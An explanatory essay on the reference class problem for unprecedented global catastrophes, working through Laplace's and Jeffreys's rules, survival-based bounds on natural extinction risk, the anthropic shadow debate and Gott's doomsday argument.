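# The reference class problem for unprecedented global catastrophes

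## What a reference class is, and what changes when the event has never happened

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. For example, an insurer estimating the chance that a house will burn down next year counts fires among similar houses. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in the chosen class. Forecasters take the outside view when they estimate from base rates and set aside the details of the particular case. The reference class problem is that one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no obvious way to choose among them.

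For houses and operations this is mostly a nuisance, but it becomes serious for an unprecedented catastrophe, meaning a global catastrophe of a kind or size that has never occurred. Human extinction is the clearest example. Because such an event has no record of its own, people who estimate its probability use records of other things, such as how long mammal species last, how often disease has killed on a vast scale, or how often nuclear-armed states have come close to war. Some of them publish a single probability for a whole century. The best known is the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 6 for an existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. How far such a figure can be trusted depends partly on an old puzzle in probability theory and partly on simple arithmetic about records that contain no events.

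### One man, several death rates

In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn illustrated the problem with a man called John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn wanted to know how likely Smith was to die within the year. In his illustrative figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, as do perhaps 90 in 100 residents of India, but only 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith's chance of dying is therefore 2%, 10% or 80%, depending on which group is used. All three rates can be correct, since each is a fact about a group and Smith belongs to all three groups. Venn's point was that any individual has an indefinite number of attributes, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and that examining Smith more closely won't show which class is properly his.

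Most people would use the cancer figure, which is reasonable because a narrower class resembles the case more closely. But each added attribute leaves fewer cases in the class, until there are too few for its frequency to be reliable. Eventually the class contains only Smith. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

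Kyburg (2013), in *Objective Probability*, turns that advice into a procedure. He lists every class to which Smith certainly belongs, with the rate for each. He then removes any class whose rate differs from that of another class on the list, unless it lies wholly inside that other class. The rate that remains is the probability. This works well on a nested series, such as men of thirty, men of thirty living in India, and men of thirty living in India with cancer. The last class remains, provided someone has collected the data to give its rate.

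The procedure fails when two classes overlap but neither contains the other, and Venn had already seen why. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. For a consumptive Englishman deciding whether to go, the procedure strikes out both classes and gives no answer. Venn thought that in practice one would go by the man's tuberculosis and ignore his nationality, but he added that this relies on medical knowledge from outside the statistics. Kyburg's remedy is to let the rates be intervals, and to treat two intervals as conflicting only if neither contains the other. This always gives an answer, but in the Madeira case the only interval left is the one for consumptive Englishmen, which runs from 0 to 1 because nobody has any figures for them.

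Estimating the chance of human extinction in the coming century raises the same problem. Humanity is both a mammal species and a builder of dangerous technologies. Rough statistics exist for each class, but not for their overlap, whose only member is humanity.

### Whether there is a right class at all

Venn and Reichenbach both took a probability to be the share of cases in some class, or in some long run of cases, in which the outcome occurs. On this view, if no class is the right one for John Smith, there is no such thing as his probability of dying, however many tables we have. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek separated two problems that earlier writers had run together: the metaphysical problem of whether a correct class exists, and the epistemological problem of how anyone could identify it.

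A theory can determine which reference class is correct without helping a forecaster identify it. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, gives the example of the mathematician Richard von Mises, who allowed probabilities only in sequences whose frequencies settle down as observations accumulate and whose outcomes follow no predictable pattern. Those two conditions might determine the correct class, but they do not tell a forecaster which class it is.

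Von Mises wrote that the probability of winning a battle "has no place in our theory", because the battle doesn't belong to any collection of trials. On that view, a probability of human extinction this century is meaningless. Hubert agrees that a scientific concept may be narrower than the everyday word, and leaves one-off events to a second, subjective notion of probability. Kyburg rejects this division. A particular coin toss is as unrepeatable as a battle, and it seems routine only because we know a lot about similar tosses. Kyburg gives the example of whether a friend, Sam, will be at home this evening. Nobody can rerun the evening, but anyone who has known Sam for years has some idea of how often he goes to the movies on a weeknight. Kyburg's view seems better for present purposes. Extinction differs from a coin toss in how little we know about similar cases, which is a very large difference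 but still one of degree.

Hájek's main claim was that changing one's theory of probability does not avoid the problem, because versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations all face it. The classical interpretation, for instance, defines probability as the share of equally possible outcomes, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If they also require beliefs to follow known frequencies, they must specify which frequencies, and so must again choose among Smith's many classes. Without this requirement, they avoid the problem, but Hájek called such theories "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should act on the resulting numbers.

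Hájek himself proposed treating conditional probability as basic. There is a probability that Smith dies given that he is a man of thirty, and another given that he has cancer, but no further unconditional fact over which the two could conflict. This removes the metaphysical problem, but Hájek conceded that the epistemological one remains, and for extinction it is the one that matters. A forecaster can state the risk given that humanity is a typical mammal species, and the risk given that humanity has nuclear weapons, but must still decide which to act on.

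Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a choice of which features of the case to consider and a rule for turning them into a number. A good method is calibrated, meaning that its predictions over a given set of events add up to the number of events that happen. If a forecaster gives 60% to each of a hundred events, about sixty should occur. Different reference classes amount to different methods, and several may be calibrated, each on its own set of events. It is therefore sensible to choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on the set one cares about. Venn made a similar observation about an insurance office with many English customers bound for Madeira. The office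 can charge them the English rate and break even, whatever happens to the consumptives among them.

Höltgen defends trust in a method that was calibrated in the past by bounding how often a sample will mislead. A method whose average error over a whole population of predictions is 0.2 will show an error below 0.05 in at most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 predictions, and in at most 0.4% of samples of 500. Such a method is therefore unlikely to achieve a good record over several hundred cases by luck. For a sample of one, however, the same formula gives a bound of 99%, which excludes almost nothing. Höltgen accepts that for rare and grave decisions, such as a choice of cancer treatment, calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for, good performance elsewhere gives only some reason for trust, and more caution than usual may be needed. *Resolving the reference class problem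 at scale*, which approaches the problem from statistics and machine learning, likewise concludes that statistical tools can reduce it across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for one individual. Höltgen's argument works well for insurers and weather services, but it does not extend to extinction, because no forecaster will ever have a run of human extinctions to be calibrated on.

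### A record with no events

If an event has never happened in the chosen reference class, dividing events by cases gives 0/n, a base rate of zero however short the record. Zero is the wrong forecast, just as it would be for a driver who has had no accidents in the first week of driving.

The classic fix comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s events in n trials, he put the chance of an event on the next trial at (s+1)/(n+2). With no events this is 1/(n+2), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Laplace applied the formula to the sunrise. Taking the traditional age of the world, about 5,000 years, he calculated a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun would fail to rise the next day. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this calculation "controversial and perhaps regretful". Venn, who found the formula hard to take seriously, named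 it the rule of succession, as *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) records.

Laplace's rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance q in every period, that the periods are independent, and that all values of q from 0 to 1 are equally plausible before we look at the record. For a given q, the probability of n periods in a row without the event is (1−q)ⁿ, so such a record makes low values of q more plausible. Rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the density (n+1)(1−q)ⁿ, which *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) writes in terms of the chance of a period without the event. The average of q under this density is 1/(n+2), which is Laplace's answer.

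Catastrophe estimates usually concern a long stretch of future time, not just the next period. The chance that the next m periods are all clear is the average of (1−q)ᵐ under the same density:

∫₀¹ (n+1)(1−q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dq = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

*Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) gives the same result in terms of the total number of trials, past and future together. Subtracting from 1 leaves the chance of at least one event in the next m periods:

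Laplace: m/(n+m+1)

A different starting assumption gives a different formula. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), that puts more weight near 0 and near 1 and less in the middle. After n clear periods the chance of an event in the next one is then 0.5/(n+1), and the chance that it is clear is (n+0.5)/(n+1). To get m clear periods, multiply the successive chances:

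(n+0.5)/(n+1) × (n+1.5)/(n+2) × … × (n+m−0.5)/(n+m)

For a record of any length, each factor (k+0.5)/(k+1) is very close to the square root of k/(k+1). Replace every factor by its square root and the product collapses, because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. What remains is the square root of n/(n+m), and the risk is:

Jeffreys: approximately 1 − √(n/(n+m))

If the future period is short compared with the record, Laplace's formula gives about m/n and Jeffreys's gives about m/(2n), half as much.

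### Humanity's record from two starting dates

To estimate the risk of human extinction over the next 100 years, we can treat each year as a trial of the statement "humanity has not gone extinct". Then m = 100, and the estimate depends on n, the number of past years we count.

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. With n = 200,000, Laplace's formula gives 100/200,101, or about 0.05%, and Jeffreys's gives 1 − √(200,000/200,100), or about 0.025%. Someone who thinks the years before nuclear weapons have little bearing on the years after them might start the record in 1945, which makes n = 81. Laplace's formula then gives 100/182, or about 55%, and Jeffreys's gives 1 − √(81/181), or about 33%.

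| Record begins | Clear years | Laplace, next 100 years | Jeffreys, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago | 200,000 | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| 1945 | 81 | 55% | 33% |
| No record at all | 0 | 99% | 94% |

None of these figures is suitable as an estimate of extinction risk, but they show how much the inputs affect the answer. Switching between Laplace and Jeffreys changes the answer by a factor of two at most in the first two rows. Moving the start date changes Laplace's answer by a factor of about 1,100, and choosing a date in between can produce any figure in that range. For example, a record that began in about 1527 would give Ord's 1 in 6 under Laplace's rule, although Ord did not derive his estimate this way.

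Choosing a start date means choosing a reference class. "Years in which humans had nuclear weapons" is a subset of "years in which humans existed", and the coming century belongs to both. Venn made the same complaint about an example from his contemporary Augustus De Morgan, in which a man who sees ten ships pass with flags should give odds of 11 to 1 that the next ship will carry one. Venn asked why De Morgan considered only whether the ships had flags, and not the flags' size and shape.

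The bottom row of the table is a reason to hesitate before following Reichenbach's advice, which would seem to favour the narrower class because the two are nested. A uniform prior on the yearly risk treats a 90% chance of extinction every year as no less plausible than a 1% chance, so before any evidence comes in, it makes extinction within a century almost certain. Two hundred thousand years without extinction are enough to outweigh that prior, but 81 years are not, and the 55% largely reflects the prior. The unit of time also matters on a record this short. If the trials are centuries instead of years, Laplace's rule gives 36% from 1945, while the figure from 200,000 years ago barely changes.

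Using the longer record means assuming that the yearly risk has stayed the same throughout. The *Treatise* repeats an old joke about the rule, which gives a child who has survived ten years an 11/12 chance of surviving another, and a man of eighty an 81/82 chance. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is absurd because the risk of death changes with age. A forecaster who counts humanity's survival from 200,000 years ago may likewise be ignoring a change in the yearly risk.

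The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane changed the prior more radically, setting aside some initial probability for the hypothesis that the event cannot happen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) works out a version with even odds on that hypothesis, in which the chance of an exception on the next trial, after n trials without one, falls to 1/(n+2)². For the year after 81 clear ones, that is about 0.015%, against Laplace's 1.2%. Haldane's change answers a common objection to the uniform prior, which makes an exception certain in the long run however good the record so far. That objection is strong for laws of nature but much weaker for human extinction, which few people think impossible and most would expect eventually, so an even chance that it can never happen is hard to defend.

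A short record without a catastrophe cannot, under any reasonable prior, distinguish one small risk from another. Martin and colleagues revisit Karl Popper's argument that evidence which fits two hypotheses equally well doesn't change their ranking. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 (roughly 10% a century) would produce 81 years without extinction with probability 92%, and a yearly risk of 1 in a million (roughly 0.01% a century) would do so with probability 99.99%. Survival since 1945 therefore raises the odds in favour of the lower risk by only about 8%, which gives someone who started out believing in the higher one little reason to change their mind. Over 200,000 years, however, a steady yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would leave survivors less than once in 10⁸⁶ tries. The long record therefore rules out the higher risk, but only if the years before 1945 are evidence about the years after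 it.

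## Humanity's survival so far and the lifespans of mammal species

For natural dangers, the years before 1945 are clearly evidence about the years since. Large asteroids hit the Earth about as often now as in the Stone Age, and humanity has lived with them for 200,000 years, so the chance that one will end it this century is probably small. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports a short version of the argument that Ord gave in an interview. If natural causes carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, humanity would have had to survive about 2,000 such centuries in a row, and the chance of that is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 540 million.

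This argument has the advantage of covering undiscovered causes. A forecaster who lists asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars and adds up their probabilities will miss any hazard that isn't on the list.

### An upper bound from survival alone

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turn the argument into a bound on the yearly risk from all natural causes together. They assume that a species faces a constant extinction rate μ, whatever its age, which is a good approximation for many groups in the fossil record. The probability that the species lasts at least t years is then

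P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt)

where T is its eventual lifespan. This is the continuous version of the (1−q)ⁿ in Laplace's calculation. If we hold t at humanity's present age and vary μ, the same expression gives the likelihood of each rate, meaning how probable that rate makes the survival we observe. The authors compare each rate with a benchmark of 1 in 100 million per year, which makes 200,000 years of survival almost certain (99.8%).

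They then ask how high μ can be before humanity's survival becomes too improbable to accept. If "too improbable" means a millionth as likely as under the benchmark, then e^(−μt) = 10⁻⁶ and μ = 13.8/t. For t = 200,000 this is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or roughly 1 in 14,000. If it means a tenth as likely, then μ = 2.3/t, or 1 in 87,000 per year. They are nearly certain that the true rate is below 1 in 14,000 and modestly confident that it is below 1 in 87,000.

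A relative likelihood of one in ten isn't the same as a 10% chance that the rate is higher, because someone who began by strongly favouring high rates could still favour them afterwards. The two are equal for a forecaster who starts out treating all rates as equally plausible, because the probability that the rate exceeds m is then e^(−mt). Such a forecaster would put a 10% chance on a yearly risk above 1 in 87,000, and their average estimate would be 0.05% per century, the same as Laplace's rule gives.

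The bounds depend only on the species' age. A species that faced no natural risk would have the same bounds after 200,000 years, so the true risk could be far lower.

Starting the record earlier lowers the bound in proportion. The 200,000-year figure is based on anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia. A fossil from Morocco is about 315,000 years old, although its braincase may be more primitive. Starting from that date lowers the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 137,000 per year. The bound falls to about 1 in 255,000 if the record starts at the split with the Neanderthals, about 588,000 years ago, and to 1 in 870,000 if it starts at the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago. The one-in-a-million bound for the whole genus is about 1 in 140,000.

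The 2-million-year record of *Homo* is weaker evidence of how long a single species is likely to last, because a genus survives as long as any of its species does. *Homo* has already lost several, including *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals. Our own line of ancestors has survived unbroken for all that time, but we single it out because it leads to us, and a forecaster who uses it should also count the related lines that ended. The bounds based on 200,000 and 315,000 years are safer for estimating the risk to *Homo sapiens*.

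### Other species and past disasters

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check the bound by comparing it with the extinction rates of other mammals. Biologists usually state these rates in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of 1, about one in a million species would go extinct each year, and an average species would last a million years.

Published extinction rates for mammals vary widely. One fossil estimate is as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, while another, for mammals of the past 66 million years, is 0.4. A third fossil study found 0.165 extinctions per million genus-years, which is lower partly because a genus outlives most of its species. Estimates from family trees built with the DNA of living species are 0.023 per million species-years for mammals and 0.219 to 0.359 for primates.

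Much of the spread in estimates comes from the method. In *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) sought a baseline for measuring human damage to other species. Earlier researchers had used 1 extinction per million species-years as a rough benchmark. Using evolutionary trees built from the DNA of land plants and animals, De Vos and colleagues found median rates between 0.023 and 0.135, and concluded that the typical rate may be closer to 0.1. These trees contain only surviving species, so a group with few living species may have produced few, or may have produced many and lost most of them. Biologists dispute whether the trees can distinguish these cases, though simulations by De Vos and colleagues suggested that errors in individual trees partly cancel in a large collection.

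A rate of 0.023 extinctions per million species-years also implies that an average mammal species lasts about 43 million years, compared with 2.5 million at a rate of 0.4. The 43-million-year figure is hard to reconcile with the fossil record of our relatives. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median span of a hominin species in the fossil record is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. If we treat those medians as half-lives, the extinction rates are about 1.1 and 0.7.

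Hominins resemble us more than other mammals do, but there are far fewer hominin species, which is the trade-off in Reichenbach's advice about narrow classes. Their extinctions are also an imperfect sample of natural ones, since our own lineage probably caused some of them.

The available figures for catastrophes are usually frequencies of the event itself. Geologists count five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or 18 if they include smaller ones. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit Earth about every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about every 6 million years. For eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, one study estimates an average interval of 1.1 million years and another estimates 17,000 years.

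The table converts all of these into probabilities per century. The upper bounds use the one-in-ten standard except in the top row.

| Evidence | What the figure measures | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years (one-in-a-million standard) | Upper bound on extinction risk | 0.7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Upper bound on extinction risk | 0.12% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | Upper bound on extinction risk | 0.07% |
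| Since the Neanderthal split | Upper bound on extinction risk | 0.04% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | Upper bound on extinction risk | 0.012% |
| Mammals, highest fossil estimate | Estimated extinction rate | 0.018% |
| Mammals of the past 66 million years, fossils | Estimated extinction rate | 0.004% |
| Mammals, DNA trees | Estimated extinction rate | 0.0002% |
| Hominins, median span of 620,000 years | Estimated extinction rate | 0.011% |
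| Hominins, corrected to 970,000 years | Estimated extinction rate | 0.007% |
| Mass extinctions, 18 in 541 million years | Frequency of the event | 0.0003% |
| Mass extinctions, five largest | Frequency of the event | 0.0001% |
| Asteroids of at least 1 km | Frequency of the event | 0.02% |
| Asteroids of at least 5 km | Frequency of the event | 0.002% |
| Supervolcanoes, every 17,000 years | Frequency of the event | 0.6% |
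| Supervolcanoes, every 1.1 million years | Frequency of the event | 0.009% |

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we separate the three kinds of figure. A bound of 0.12% and an estimate of 0.004% are compatible, because the bound is only an upper limit on the risk. However, the highest mammal estimate, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, does conflict with the one-in-ten bound from the genus *Homo*, which it exceeds. At that rate, a lineage would have only about a 3% chance of surviving 2 million years. This is a further reason not to rely on the tightest bound, although humans may also be harder to kill off than a typical mammal because they have a large population, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. Their large bodies and long generations make them somewhat more vulnerable.

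The frequencies overstate the risk of extinction, since humanity would survive many of these events. Frequent supervolcanic eruptions are the clearest case. One eruption every 17,000 years exceeds the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year, so if every such eruption killed everyone, humanity's survival would be surprising. The rate is slightly below the most conservative bound, 1 in 14,000, although Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds that bound too.

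The largest eruption of the past 2 million years was that of the Toba volcano in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have linked it to a sharp fall in the human population, but other evidence suggests that it didn't cause one. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after the eruption. Some African climate records show no severe volcanic winter, although they average over decades and so could miss a short one. Most of our close ape relatives show no population collapse at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

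Together, these classes suggest a natural extinction risk of roughly 0.01% per century or less. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) over the next hundred years, according to AlterNet. His estimate is close to the hominin rate and above most of the mammal estimates, so it seems reasonable and perhaps a little cautious.

### Four ways for observers to arise

All the bounds from humanity's own record rely on its survival as evidence of low risk. One objection is that people who study the record will find that their species survived, however dangerous the world is, because nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out early. This possible distortion of the evidence is called an observation selection effect. For example, if humans could evolve only after 10 million years without an asteroid impact, any human geologist would find 10 million years without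 an impact, whatever the true rate.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this could matter. They suppose that a new species must wait a time S before it can study its own past, a stage they call observerhood. They then calculate the probability of a record at least as long as ours among species that survive to reach that stage:

L*(μ) = P(T > t | T > S, μ)

The result depends on how S varies, and they try four models.

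In the simplest model, a species gains observers through a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, which has the same probability θ each year. The evidence from humanity's survival weakens only slightly if such an event is very rare, even though every observer would then belong to a lucky species. As θ approaches zero, the adjusted likelihood approaches (1+μt)e^(−μt), which still falls quickly as μ rises. The bound of 1 in 14,000 per year loosens to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 50,000.

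Humanity's long survival is still evidence against a high extinction risk because, in a dangerous world, the few species that produce observers do so early. Suppose species typically go extinct after 1,000 years and typically need a million years to produce observers. Almost every species would die out first. The rare exceptions would produce observers after about 1,000 years on average, since nearly all the species that take longer would already be extinct. Their scientists would look back on a record of about 1,000 years, so humanity's record of 200,000 years would be very surprising in such a world.

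In another model, observerhood becomes more likely over time, as it might if growing populations sped up cultural change. In a third, it requires several chance steps in sequence, such as toolmaking, language and writing. With two steps, or a moderately increasing rate, the typical observer in the same dangerous world would still have a record of only about 2,000 years. The bias becomes severe only when early observers are almost impossible. The third model needs about 16 steps for a typical observer to find a 200,000-year record at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year. The chance of reaching observerhood within 10,000 years is then less than one in a trillion.

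In the fourth and most extreme model, observerhood takes a fixed time τ. The adjusted likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 200,000 years, the expression equals 1 for every μ, and humanity's survival no longer distinguishes a safe world from a deadly one. No species can reach observerhood before τ, so even in the deadliest world every observer finds a survival record at least that long.

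Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model because it assumes enormous luck in survival but allows none in development. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, a species has less than a 1 in 200 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. If we accept luck on that scale, it is odd to rule out that science could have arrived early through similar luck. They also point out that the artwork, ornaments and fine blades associated with modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, while traces of art and advanced tools in Africa go back as far as 164,000 years. Making art requires far less scientific development than dating fossils, so this is modest evidence about when science could have begun, but it does count against a strict timetable.

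The other species in the table provide a partly independent check. Whether an ancient mammal species died out had little effect on whether humans would later exist to study it, so its lifespan is much less affected by this kind of selection.

### The anthropic shadow

A stronger version of the objection is that geological records systematically understate the frequency of events that could have killed us, as Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The "shadow" covers the histories that nobody could observe because a disaster left no observers. Ćirković had used a similar model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which also points out that the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs had to be within a narrow range of sizes to lead to humans.

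Their basic model has a catastrophe that occurs with probability P in a given period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Someone who looks back on the period must have survived it. For such a person, the probability that it contained a catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the probability a survivor would infer from the past is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times as high. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they hold that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the past for events that would certainly kill everyone.

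They expect the problem to affect estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces on Earth. Astronomical evidence reduces the problem. For instance, we can estimate the likelihood of a close encounter with a star from a count of nearby stars, which doesn't depend on whether the Earth has had such an encounter.

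Ćirković and colleagues also criticise a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years at higher energies than any collider could reach, so if such collisions could destroy a planet, they would have done so already. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common, because we could only exist on a planet that had survived.

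Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow creates no bias. Thomas holds that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that the fact that we could not easily have had other evidence makes no difference in itself. Thomas imagines Jack, who lives many generations into the history of a world with occasional supervolcanic eruptions. Jack knows what share of eruptions kill all life, counts the non-fatal ones in the geological record, and wants to estimate P, the chance of an eruption before each generation.

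The factor of 5.5 is correct when P is known and the record is not. If Jack knew that P was one half, he should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in 11, because histories with more eruptions rarely have survivors. But Jack knows the record and is trying to find P, so he must also consider how likely he was to be there under each value of P.

A small example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose there are equally many planets of two kinds. On dangerous planets an eruption occurs in half of all periods, and on calm planets in one period in 11. On both, life survives a tenth of eruptions. After 11 periods, 0.14% of the dangerous planets still have life, compared with 39% of the calm ones. A record of exactly one eruption is more common among the surviving dangerous planets (39%) than among the surviving calm ones (10%), which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe.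 But there are about 280 times as many calm survivors, so a planet with life and exactly one past eruption is about 72 times as likely to be calm as dangerous. Jack should therefore treat the frequency in his record as roughly the true frequency.

Thomas makes the same point with a coin and a dog. Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias while his dog watches, and the dog barks at some fixed share of heads. If the dog happens not to bark, there were probably fewer heads than usual. But once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence tells him nothing further about the coin. In symbols, if f is the share of heads in n tosses, p the coin's bias towards heads and q the chance that the dog stays quiet after a head, then

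Pr(f and no bark | p) = Pr(f | p) × q^(fn)

and the last factor doesn't contain p. Fatal eruptions take the place of barks in Jack's case.

One objection is that Jacob's case may be different because a bark would not have killed him. Thomas responds by introducing Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so the survival of life there is ordinary evidence for her. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about both planets, including the number of eruptions. The only remaining difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could affect what either should believe about the frequency of volcanoes. So if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

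Thomas applies the same reasoning to the four models of observerhood. The adjusted likelihood treats the arrival of observers as given and considers only what the length of the record adds. But the arrival of observers after a long wait is itself evidence that the species was not in great danger. The full likelihood is

P(T ≥ t ≥ S | μ) = P(S ≤ t | T ≥ t) × e^(−μt)

For natural risks, the chance of reaching observerhood by now, given survival until now, doesn't depend on μ. The formula is therefore the original likelihood multiplied by a constant, so the original bounds hold even in the fixed-time model. On this account, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were right about the bounds and didn't need to argue that a fixed waiting time is implausible.

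The correction also strengthens a bound on the frequency of vacuum collapse, a speculative physical event that would destroy the Earth and everything near it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the shadow by using the Earth's relatively late formation as evidence instead of its survival. They concluded, at 95% confidence, that the average interval between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas's method uses the full 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and raises this lower bound to about 4.5 billion years.

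Survivorship bias does occur in other settings, as an example from Thomas shows. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians with a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack, since no living centenarian has. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100, their survival would be excellent evidence in the diet's favor. The disagreement over the anthropic shadow is largely about which of these cases humanity resembles.

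*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 essay by Toby Crisford, had already made much the same argument and tested it with a hypothetical game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player who survives the first round must play a second, with either gun. Players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 times, so surviving the first round is evidence that the gun is the safer one.

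Crisford could defend the shadow only by also assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that we must reason as if we were random members of the set of observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. The first assumption is plausible enough, but the choice of observers looks arbitrary. It isn't clear what "the same point" would mean for life elsewhere, and if we include observers from other times, the shadow in its original form disappears.

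Thomas's argument also makes the contestable assumption that Jill should match her beliefs to the known chances when she already knows who she is. Someone who did this earlier, while imagining that they might be anyone, would shift towards histories with fewer people on learning their identity. That shift leads to the doomsday argument, which infers a short future for humanity from our place among everyone who will ever live. The shift would apply to Jill as much as to Jack, so it isn't an effect of the shadow. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on such matters. This seems right, since otherwise even the odds on a coin toss could depend on whether heads would lead to more births.

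The dispute matters little for the bounds based on humanity's survival so far. Under the simplest model of observerhood, the adjustment that Thomas rejects loosens those bounds by less than a factor of two.

### Risks that our ancestors did not face

The more serious limit, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state themselves, is that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. It still holds if the rate varied in the past, provided today's rate is no higher than the average over the whole record. That assumption is reasonable for asteroids. But nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI added nothing to the risk for almost all of the 200,000 years, so surviving those years is no evidence that they are safe.

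Some risks are partly natural. A new disease can arise naturally and then spread by air travel, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound still limits the natural part of such risks. If natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the danger at least 14-fold. Under the bound from the genus *Homo*, the multiplier would have to be about 870.

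Ord (2015) argued in *Will we cause our own extinction?* that human activity produces at least ten times as much extinction risk as nature does. Humanity's survival record is evidence only about the natural risk. For the human risk, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough calculation based on the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most conservative bound on the yearly risk from nature. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement about a single crisis.

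## All humans who will ever live: the class used in the doomsday argument

Survival records and fossil species are little help with dangers that began in the twentieth century. The doomsday argument is an attempt to estimate humanity's prospects without studying particular dangers. Its reference class consists of observers, usually all the humans who will ever live, rather than past catastrophes or extinct species. The person making the estimate reasons as if they were a random member of that class, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. If trillions of people are still to come, we are among the earliest humans, which would be surprising for a random member. Supporters of the argument take this as evidence that there will not be trillions more.

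### A random moment in time

In 1993 the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version that uses only time. Suppose that the present is a random moment in humanity's whole history, and let f be the share of that history that has already passed. There is then a 95% chance that f lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The ratio of the future to the past is

future / past = (1 − f) / f

which equals 1/39 when f is 0.975 and 39 when f is 0.025. There is therefore a 95% chance that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species about 200,000 years old, Gott concluded that we should last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million. In an interview, PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*, he pointed out that this fits the average lifespan of mammal species, which he put at 2 million years. The agreement is weak support, because the upper limit is about 1,500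 times the lower one.

Gott's reasoning also gives the probability that humanity will end within any given period. If humanity has existed for n years, it will end within the next m years only if f, the fraction of its lifespan already past, is greater than n/(n+m). The probability of that is m/(n+m). If humanity has existed for 200,000 years, its probability of ending within the next 100 is about 0.05%. Laplace's rule gives the same figure, since the two formulas differ only by 1 in the denominator.

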